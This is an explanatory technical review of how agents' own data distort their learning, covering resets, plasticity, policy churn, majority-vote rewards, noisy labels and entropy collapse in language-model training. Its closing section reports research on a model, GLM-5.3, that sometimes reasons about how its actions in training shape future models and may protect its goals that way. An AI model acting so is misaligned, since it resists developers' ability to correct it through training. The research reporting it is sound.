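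A reset also removes the advantage of early records. In the million-step example, if the last reset comes at step 800,000, the new weights are trained about 22 times on every record from before the reset, whether it dates from step 1,000 or step 500,000.

Emptying the buffer at each reset made DrQ learn almost from scratch. The buffer contains what the agent has found out about its environment, including rewards that took it a long time to reach, and without it the agent has to find everything again, starting with random behaviour. A reset agent that keeps its buffer can relearn its old behaviour quickly, within a few thousand steps on one running task.

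Even with the buffer, performance drops for a while after each reset, which can be dangerous outside a simulation. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes agents that become overcautious after heavy penalties early in training, much as in the hot stove effect. Resetting a deep Q-network to overcome this caution led to significantly more failures during training. Reset Deep Ensembles, a method that *AltNet* (2025) describes, can reduce the drop by keeping several networks and resetting one at a time.

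### Diverging values or loss of plasticity

The new agent that inherited the buffer had two advantages over the failed one. Its value estimates had not diverged, and its network had not lost plasticity, the ability to fit new targets. Neither swapping the buffer nor a reset can show which advantage mattered, because the agent has both in either case.

Hussing and colleagues designed their test with 1,000 random samples to repeat the priming experiment, and they attribute the damage more to diverging values than to overfitting. Their agents recovered slowly, which contradicts the earlier finding that the damage was permanent, but their test used an easier task and ten times as many initial samples. They also found divergence in ordinary training with 32 updates per step, on a task where a simulated humanoid runs. This divergence began at various times, so early experience cannot be the whole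 explanation.

Some of the primed agents did seem to lose plasticity. Their value estimates fell suddenly from very high to very low, and their networks' internal features collapsed into fewer dimensions. Some networks recovered when new data arrived, but others did not. Preventing the divergence was still very effective. With normalised features and eight updates per step, agents did about as well as agents with resets and 32 updates per step.

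Many studies infer plasticity from performance, as *AltNet* does, but an agent can also perform badly because its data or value estimates are poor. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured it more directly. They took a critic during training, added a random amount between −1 and 1 to each of its outputs, and trained it briefly to match the results. Plasticity is the share of the error that this training removes:

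plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

A critic that removes 90% of the error scores 0.9. Because the targets are artificial, a low score cannot come from poor rewards or from errors in the agent's bootstrapped targets.

Bordne and Biedenkapp trained soft actor-critic agents on three simulated robot tasks and added noise to what the agents observed. On the four-legged running task, most runs that did no better than random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity, and noise made this more common. The loss was greatest early in training, as the primacy bias would suggest. But with the most noise, the ordinary agent's values also diverged dramatically on this task, and they conclude that stable values matter more than plasticity in such settings. The two problems may be connected, because earlier research found that training a network on very large targets damages its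 plasticity.

Low plasticity does not explain every failure. On a humanoid walking task, agents often failed after losing only a little plasticity, and their value estimates did not diverge in the same way. On the easiest task, the more plastic agents did slightly worse. Resets were the best remedy under observation noise, and their advantage grew as the noise increased. Adding layer normalisation to resets made the results worse, even though each helped on its own on the two harder tasks.

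Indirect measures of plasticity can mislead. Researchers often count how many independent dimensions a network's features span, because a collapse in this number often accompanies poor learning. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) constructs tasks on which this measure looks good even though gradient descent cannot reduce the network's error.

A network can lose plasticity even if it has no influence on its data. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) trained networks to predict values in a series of simple chains of states, with no actions to choose. An ordinary network's errors grew as it moved through more tasks, while a Transformer with experience replay kept improving. Early data can also cause lasting harm outside reinforcement learning. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), small models learned a task substantially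 worse if they had first trained on a different kind of data, but this effect almost disappeared in large enough models.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found a related effect when they combined ordinary training with reinforcement learning. They first taught a network to recognise handwritten digits from a set where the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then rewarded it for correct answers and measured its coverage, the share of test images it classified correctly at least once in several tries. Coverage shrank in this network but not in one that started reinforcement learning with random weights. Extra practice on the rare digits raised coverage at first, then lowered it because the network forgot the common ones, so correcting an early bias with new data can create another bias.

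The primacy bias and plasticity loss can both occur without self-generated data, but such data can make them worse. For example, a robot that cannot learn to stand collects more data from lying on the floor.

### Learning from another agent's play

An agent's own data can preserve its mistakes. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained two agents in tandem to test whether data from a better agent would be safer. An active agent played Atari games and filled a replay buffer. A passive agent learned from the same samples in the same order, but played only when the researchers tested it. Both were Double DQN agents with the same architecture, and their networks initially differed only in their random weights.

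The design follows a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Two young animals saw the same scenes, but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision.

The active agent's success shows that its data were good enough for a network of this kind, but the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from them, except in the easiest games, such as Pong. Halfway through training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 games. Their value estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took, but less similar for other actions. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

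Starting with a good policy did not prevent the failure. In a "forked" version of the experiment, the researchers trained an agent, copied it, and froze the original's policy. The original kept playing, and the copy continued to learn from the data from the original's games. The copy started with a successful policy and learned from data which that same policy had generated, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

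### Why the passive agent fails

The passive agent computes its targets from its own untested values, but this bootstrapping seems to explain only a small part of its failure. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave it exactly the same targets as the active agent, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but its performance improved only a little.

In another forked experiment, the copy learned, without bootstrapping, to predict the returns the original had received. Its predictions became accurate for the recorded behaviour, but its play still collapsed. Ostrovski and colleagues also tried this with a new network instead of a copy, and it never played better than random. Bootstrapping can make passive learning worse, but these results rule it out as the main cause.

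The main cause seems to be too little data on actions the active agent avoids. The passive agent has to estimate the values of those actions mostly by extrapolating from other actions. It then takes whichever action it rates highest, so a single overestimate can change its behaviour.

Changes to the data support this explanation. The passive agent did better, relative to the active one, when the active agent took more random actions. Having the game randomly repeat the previous action made no real difference, since this did not add untried actions to the data. A replay buffer four times as large slowed the passive agent's decline but did not prevent it. Variety helped more than quantity in the forked experiments, where performance collapsed more slowly with a fixed buffer of records from many earlier policies than with an endless supply of new records from one frozen policy.

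The network's flexibility also matters. More updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so it was not simply undertrained. On small control problems, the gap between the agents tended to be larger for deeper networks and smaller for wider ones. When the passive agent used the active agent's first four layers and trained only its own fifth and final layer, it performed as well as the active agent.

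Copying the active agent's values for every action, including those it did not take, also removed most of the gap, and all of it in some games. These values gave the passive agent information about the untaken actions that the game records lacked.

### How much of its own data an agent needs

To find out how much of its own experience the passive agent needed, the researchers let it play too and mixed the resulting data into its training samples. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the samples came from its own play, and disappeared when half did.

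A calculation suggests why a small share of the passive agent's own data helps so much. Suppose a game has four actions and the active agent picks one at random 1% of the time. In a state where it otherwise avoids an action, only 0.25% of its records from that state include the action. A passive agent that mistakenly rates the action highest would take it 99.25% of the time under the same rule. If a tenth of the training sample comes from the passive agent and both agents reach the state equally often, the action's share rises to about 10%, so the passive agent trains on the action it overrates about 40 times as often.

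Another agent's records provide little of this corrective feedback unless that agent makes the same mistakes. But the passive agent would learn little from its own play about a good action that it underrates, and records from an agent that takes that action would help. Mixing the two sources therefore has an advantage over using either alone.

The experiment with the inherited buffer fits this account. The new agent, which could act on its estimates and collect the results, learned well from a failed agent's records. The passive agent could not do this, and it learned badly even from a successful agent's records. A reset agent has the same advantage as the new agent, because it inherits records from earlier policies and immediately starts adding its own. Unlike Kuriksha's households, which could calculate the results of outside situations, an Atari agent usually has to try an action to see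 what follows.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless something other than interaction, such as strong regularisation, constrains the network. Their results show that good logged data may not be enough for a standard deep Q-network, but do not imply that learning from logs is impossible.

### Policy churn

An agent's own data are more varied than its exploration rule alone would make them, because its preferred actions change constantly. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that across 15 Atari games, a single update changed the highest-rated action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the highest-rated action in 10% of states.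 The median guess was 1,000, but the correct answer was about one.

If each update changes the preferred action in 10% of states, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times per state on average. Most of these changes probably don't improve the policy. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent had stopped improving. Such changes can be harmless when several actions work equally well, for example while the ball is far away.

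Schaul and colleagues tested whether churn in the agent's behaviour helps it explore. They switched off random actions after the first 2% of training, and in many games the agent still learned well. They also reduced churn by letting the target network choose the actions, since it changed only every 120,000 frames, or about 7,500 updates. This lowered performance in some games even with random actions switched on. When they reduced churn and switched off random actions together, performance collapsed in most games.

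Churn comes from large, noisy updates to a network in which each update can affect every state. It stayed high when the researchers fixed the data and replaced bootstrapped targets with observed returns, but dropped sharply when they trained only the last layer. So the loop between policy and data does not cause churn, although churn affects the loop by changing which actions the agent tries.

This accidental exploration probably favours actions with estimates close to the best, since a small update can make theirs the highest. A good action with a very low estimate would benefit much less, so churn does not reliably correct the hot stove effect.

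Churn can also harm learning. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) describe how unintended changes in values and in the policy reinforce each other. An update to one group of states changes the values of others, which alters the actions the actor learns there. Those actions then enter the critic's next targets. Their method, CHAIN, penalises changes in the network's outputs for a separate sample of states during each update. It reduced churn and improved either learning speed or final performance in a range of tasks.

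Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* that churn grew as agents lost plasticity. Limiting churn helped prevent a collapse in the variety of ways the network could respond to updates.

Reducing churn does not necessarily remove its benefit for exploration. Schaul and colleagues let a separate copy of the network choose the actions, and refreshing that copy only every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. An agent may therefore need only a small part of the churn that training produces.

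## Language models trained on their own answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Developers often use this training to improve reasoning in mathematics and code, where a program can check the final answer.

### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

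In a typical update, the model writes a group of answers to one question, say eight. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of its group:

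A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The result, A, is the answer's advantage. The update makes every token of an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

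GRPO doesn't estimate future reward, so it doesn't bootstrap and doesn't need a target network. PPO, an older method, usually does train a value network. But a model trained with GRPO still generates its own training data, and in some methods its answers also determine the reward. An error in the policy can then enter the learning signal without any value estimate.

Many versions also penalise the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, but that model does not compute the reward.

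### Rewarding the majority answer

Questions with known answers are scarce, so some methods train on questions without known answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers each question several times, and an answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one.

Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.3 and another wrong answer with probability 0.2. Each round of training doubles the probability of the majority answer, then rescales all three to add up to 1. In the first round, doubling gives 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, so the right answer's probability falls to 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. After the second round, it is 0.12.

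| Rounds of training | Majority answer (wrong) | Right answer | Other answer | Chance of a right answer in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 14% |

The average reward is the share of answers that match the majority, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in two rounds while accuracy falls from 0.3 to 0.12. If the model were rewarded for matching the true answer, the right answer's probability would be 0.46 after one round and 0.63 after two. The learner in the two-option example could have corrected its mistake by trying the risky option more often, but giving the right answer more often would not correct this model, because that answer gets no reward.

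The doubling does not always repeat. *SIMIT* (2026), which applies such training to models that process images as well as text, analyses a policy tied to a fixed reference model. Suppose the reward always has the same weight and each round finds the exact optimum. The right answer then becomes less likely in the first round, which gives the probabilities 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13, and later rounds leave all three unchanged.

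Real votes use small samples, so chance matters too. With samples of three and ties broken at random, the right answer in the example wins the first vote 28% of the time. If it wins, its probability rises to 0.46, above the wrong answer's 0.38, and later votes tend to favour it.

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice questions, where an answer is a single token, and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they trained on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and no other answer overtook the winner.

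If two answers start close together and each answer has its own adjustable score, the runner-up wins with probability

P(Z > gap / (σ√η))

Here Z is a standard normal variable, the gap is the initial difference between the two scores, σ measures the noise in the votes, and η is the step size. In one of their simulations, the runner-up won 30% of the time. According to the formula, steps a quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%. Smaller steps make the model's initial favourite more likely to win, whether or not it is right.

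A real network uses the same weights to produce all its answers, so a change in one answer's score can affect the others. As the less popular answers lose votes, their scores fall, and this can also lower the score of one of the two leading answers. An answer that starts slightly behind can then have the better chance of winning. Hwang and colleagues measured these links between answers before training and predicted the winners more accurately than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes.

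### Why wrong votes often do little damage

Majority voting works better in practice than the three-answer example suggests. Zuo and colleagues used it to train a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. After training, the majority of the model's 64 answers was right on 85.2% of MATH-500 problems, up from 66.4%. Making the model favour its existing majority answer to each question more strongly could not have produced this gain, because the majority answers would have stayed the same.

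Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute the gain to the weights that all questions share. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers in batches of at least 64 questions, and the rest came from the other questions. If the correct votes on those questions push the weights in a common direction while the wrong votes push in unrelated ones, the wrong votes mostly cancel. For example, 100 pushes of one unit each add up to 100 units if they share a direction, but to about 10 if their directions are unrelated.

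To test this, the researchers compared the update from majority votes with the update from true answers, using the same sampled text. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction on all five models. They also corrupted the true rewards. On a scale where 1 means the same direction as the uncorrupted update, flipping 20% of the rewards at random gave 1.01. Flipping 20% by a rule based on answer length gave 0.29, and flipping 31% by that rule made the update point slightly the wrong way. The number of errors therefore matters less than whether they have something in common.

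They then trained a 4-billion-weight model on votes for 20 steps. Its majority answer became correct on 13 of the 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training on true answers still worked better, raising majority accuracy over all of MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for votes. The errors of successive updates were also weakly related, so over nine steps they built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would have.

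These results are compatible with the lock-in that Hwang and colleagues found. Wilson and colleagues drew large batches of varied questions for a short run, and they expect voting to fail if training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate. Hwang and colleagues trained on small sets of questions long enough for that to happen. Voting also fails more often on harder benchmarks, where *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a sharply higher share of questions with a wrong majority. Its remedy is to check answers with outside tools and give verified ones more weight in the vote.

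### Measuring how far the reward follows the model

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a study that first appeared in October 2025, introduced ways to measure the problem. Let r be the reward that an answer receives in training, r* the reward it would get from a checker that knows the truth, and r̃ the reward it would get if only the model's own answers counted. Averaging over a group of answers,

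reward noise = average of |r − r*|

self-feedback bias = 1 − average of |r − r̃|

In the three-answer example, the majority vote gives the wrong reward to every majority answer and every right answer. Reward noise is therefore 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 at the start and rises to 0.92 after two rounds as the model becomes more confident. Self-feedback bias is 1, the maximum, because the reward depends entirely on the model's own vote. A softer rule rewards each answer with its share of the vote (0.5, 0.3 or 0.2), which lowers the noise to 0.5 but leaves self-feedback bias at 1.

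A third measure shows whether the errors mainly over-reward wrong answers or under-reward right ones. To separate the effects, Tan and colleagues started with true rewards on arithmetic problems and added each kind of error. More noise slowed learning and eventually made it collapse. At the same noise level, over-rewarding wrong answers did more harm than under-rewarding right ones. Self-feedback bias strengthened good updates when the majority answer was right and bad updates when it was wrong.

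Their remedy, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), pools the answers of two models. Suppose a second model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35. Averaged with the first model's, these become 0.35, 0.375 and 0.275, so the right answer now has the highest probability. The reward blends the pooled vote with each answer's share of that vote, with more weight on the vote when the models are confident. When confidence is low, the method also uses fewer majority answers for training. The two models train on different questions, which helps keep their mistakes different, and the researchers merge them into one at the end.

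The table gives scores on six mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the average over eight tries, and coverage is the share of problems the model solves at least once in eight tries.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |
| A language model as judge | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of the vote | 27.1 | 31.6 |
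| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |

RLER closed more than half of the gap between the best earlier method and training with true answers. The softer rule did worse than a plain majority vote, despite its lower noise in the example. All the self-rewarded models, including RLER's, solved fewer problems in eight tries than the model had before training. Pooling also depends on the models making different mistakes, since two models that favour the same wrong answer would confirm it.

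Evidence from outside the model is a stronger check. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery company's customer-service model that learns from its own failures. A separate, more capable model finds the failures, decides whether the customer-service model or another component caused them, and prepares a corrected reply. The customer-service model, given the diagnosis and correction, then acts as its own teacher. A person must approve each new version. This is self-distillation rather than reinforcement learning, but the model's behaviour and its training data affect each other in the same way.

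Over five rounds, the share of conversations that failed inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The pass rate on a simulation test improved much less, from 93.0% to 94.1%. This test checks whether actions such as refunds took place, so the model cannot pass just by reporting them. User satisfaction went from 4.6 percentage points below that of the company's previous model to 1.7 points above it. The results depended heavily on how the model learned from the corrections. When the researchers trained it to prefer corrected replies over faulty ones, it began handing customers to a human immediately and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

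### When successful episodes contain errors

An outside check of the result does not always break the loop. *EmbodyAgent* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) trained a model with 9 billion weights to control a simulated robot arm by writing short Python programs. The model receives the output of each program before it writes the next. The simulator, rather than the model, determines whether the task has succeeded.

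Supervised training on a stronger model's successful episodes brought the model to 14 successes in 100 test episodes, and reinforcement learning then improved it further. In rounds 11 to 20, fewer than 5 test episodes in 100 were classed as runtime errors, meaning the program crashed while running. That number began to rise in round 21 and stayed between 63 and 69 from round 24 to round 32. Successes fell from 40 to 34.

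Dai and colleagues traced the surge to a loop in the episode transcripts. When a program crashes, its error message stays in the history that the model uses to write its next program. Some episodes succeed despite several crashes. These episodes get a positive advantage, which the update applies to everything the model wrote, including the programs that crashed. The model becomes more likely to write similar programs, and their error messages fill the histories of later episodes.

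The reward included a penalty of 0.05 for each crash, subtracted from 1 for a success and from 0 for most failures. But GRPO calculates advantages by dividing by the group's standard deviation, and this can cancel the penalty. Suppose one episode in a group of eight succeeds after three crashes and earns 0.85, while the other seven fail without crashing and earn 0. The successful episode's advantage is 2.47, the same as it would have been without any crashes. The penalty does have an effect if the group also contains successes without crashes. With four clean successes, two successes after three crashes and two clean failures, the advantages are about 0.65, 0.31 and −1.60. The model still learns from the successes with crashes, but about half as strongly as from the clean ones.

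By round 64, runtime-error episodes had fallen to 14 in 100 and successes had risen to 84. Dai and colleagues credit the penalty and limits on the training episodes. They stopped an episode after four crashes, redrew programs that were not valid Python and replaced failed episodes that had become extremely long. But all of these measures had been in place since the first round, so they did not prevent the surge, and a single training run cannot show which of them ended it. The penalty may have taken effect only once clean successes were common enough.

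The overall success rate kept rising until round 26, so the problem was not visible there early on. Dai and colleagues noticed it because they also recorded the type of each failure after every round.

### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

Wrong answers can also come from a fixed set of labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a mathematics model on 12,769 problems labeled only with the model's own earlier mistakes. Previous research had reported that such labels worked almost as well as correct ones, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels in that research were right, and removed them.

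With the remaining labels, which were wrong, accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with correct ones. The average reward, however, was 149% higher, because the model already tended to give the answers they rewarded. Judged by reward alone, the wrong labels would have seemed to work better. The model's output also became less varied and its reasoning shorter. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

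Random numbers as labels did more harm than labels that matched the model's errors, and left the model worse than before training. The matching labels are harder to notice, however. When half of the labels were wrong, none of five improved training algorithms made up for the errors. On a task where models turn questions into database queries, ordinary human errors in the original labels lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% compared with training on corrected labels.

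Wilson and colleagues found that random errors in up to 30% of rewards left the direction of the update intact, but they measured single updates in which most rewards were right. In Zhu and Kang's main experiment, no label was right, so no correct labels could offset the errors, and the model trained on the same labels three times. These differences may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. Using fixed labels may also be a weakness in itself. Wilson and colleagues report that votes from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current one, but were much less useful for training.

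### Losing variety

Entropy measures how varied a model's answers are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the probability of each. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer. In the majority-vote example, H falls from 1.49 to 0.92 after two rounds and to 0.23 after five. Researchers call such a rapid fall entropy collapse.

Correct rewards also reduce entropy, and some of this reduction is intended, since a model that has learned the right answer should give it consistently. Reducing entropy does harm when it eliminates alternatives before training has identified the best one. Suppose a developer replaced the majority vote in the example with true answers after five rounds. Only 14% of groups of eight would contain a right answer. In the other 86%, every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing, so the policy would be in a learning trap even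 though the reward was now correct.

A common remedy is an extra reward for exploration. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested this with a small language model and 64 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options. In one version of the training, a model whose answers were still varied did not collapse when the bonus was 50% to 88% of the strength that the theory predicts is needed to free a collapsed model. A model that started out collapsed stayed collapsed at strengths that had protected the first, and recovered only when the bonus was stronger.

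The same experiment shows how errors on different questions can become biased in the same direction. The correct options differed, but the model used the same weights to answer every question, so it mostly settled on the same letter for all of them.

### Amplification or new ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or mainly makes them use their existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence concerns pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries.

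Training can raise a model's success rate on a single try while lowering its chance of solving a problem in many tries. Suppose an untrained model solves one problem with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.05, and training raises the first probability to 0.95 and lowers the second to 0. The average chance of solving a problem in one try rises from 28% to 48%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries falls from 98% to 50%.

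Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard training often improved success in one try but not in k tries when k was large, and sometimes reduced success at large k. The usual explanation is that a problem with no correct answer in its group gives training nothing to reinforce, while training on other problems removes rare solutions. Tan and colleagues' results with true answers fit this explanation, since accuracy rose from 25.7% to 38.9% while coverage in eight tries rose only from 54.8% to 55.5%.

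Studies of individual tokens also suggest that the changes are small. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several in which most of the gain came from a few tokens where the untrained model was unsure how to continue. Inserting the trained model's choices at those points gave the untrained model most of the trained model's accuracy. In another study, giving the untrained model a short opening such as "Alright" produced much of the gain. The untrained model therefore probably had most of the ability already.

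By contrast, Zhu and Kang found that training with correct labels let the model solve more problems, whether it had one attempt or many. They used the same 7-billion-parameter model as Tan and colleagues but different training problems and test sets, so the result may depend on those differences.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities could appear because training improves single steps on problems the model can already solve, and the model can then chain those steps into solutions it did not produce before. As a rough calculation, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right with probability 0.5 solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 tries. If training on easier problems raises that probability to 0.9, it succeeds in about 35% of tries. A model trained only on the ten-step problem would almost never produce a correct solution to learn from.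 *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* likewise argues that a model needs some outside structure before it can learn from rewards on its hardest problems.

The dispute is partly about definitions. A solution with a probability of one in 1,000 is within the untrained model's range if someone draws several thousand answers, but in ordinary use the model cannot solve the problem. Amplification can also achieve a lot. The robot-arm model went from 14 to 84 successes by reinforcing episodes it completed itself, with no further examples from a stronger model. The two sides agree that the model must produce some successes, at least on easier problems or single steps, before a correct reward can help, so the early loss of variety is a problem on either view.

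### Models that reason about their own training

A model could in principle also affect its later training on purpose. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe such reasoning in the language model GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report published by the safety organisation Apollo Research in October 2026. In transcripts of standard behavioural tests, they noticed that the model occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models, although the tests did not mention training or future models. It sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. It seemed to be protecting goals it apparently believed its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn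 reward during reinforcement learning. The transcripts came from tests of a finished model, so they do not show whether such reasoning has a lasting effect. To establish one, researchers would have to show that the reasoning changed what the model did in training and that the resulting updates changed its later behaviour.
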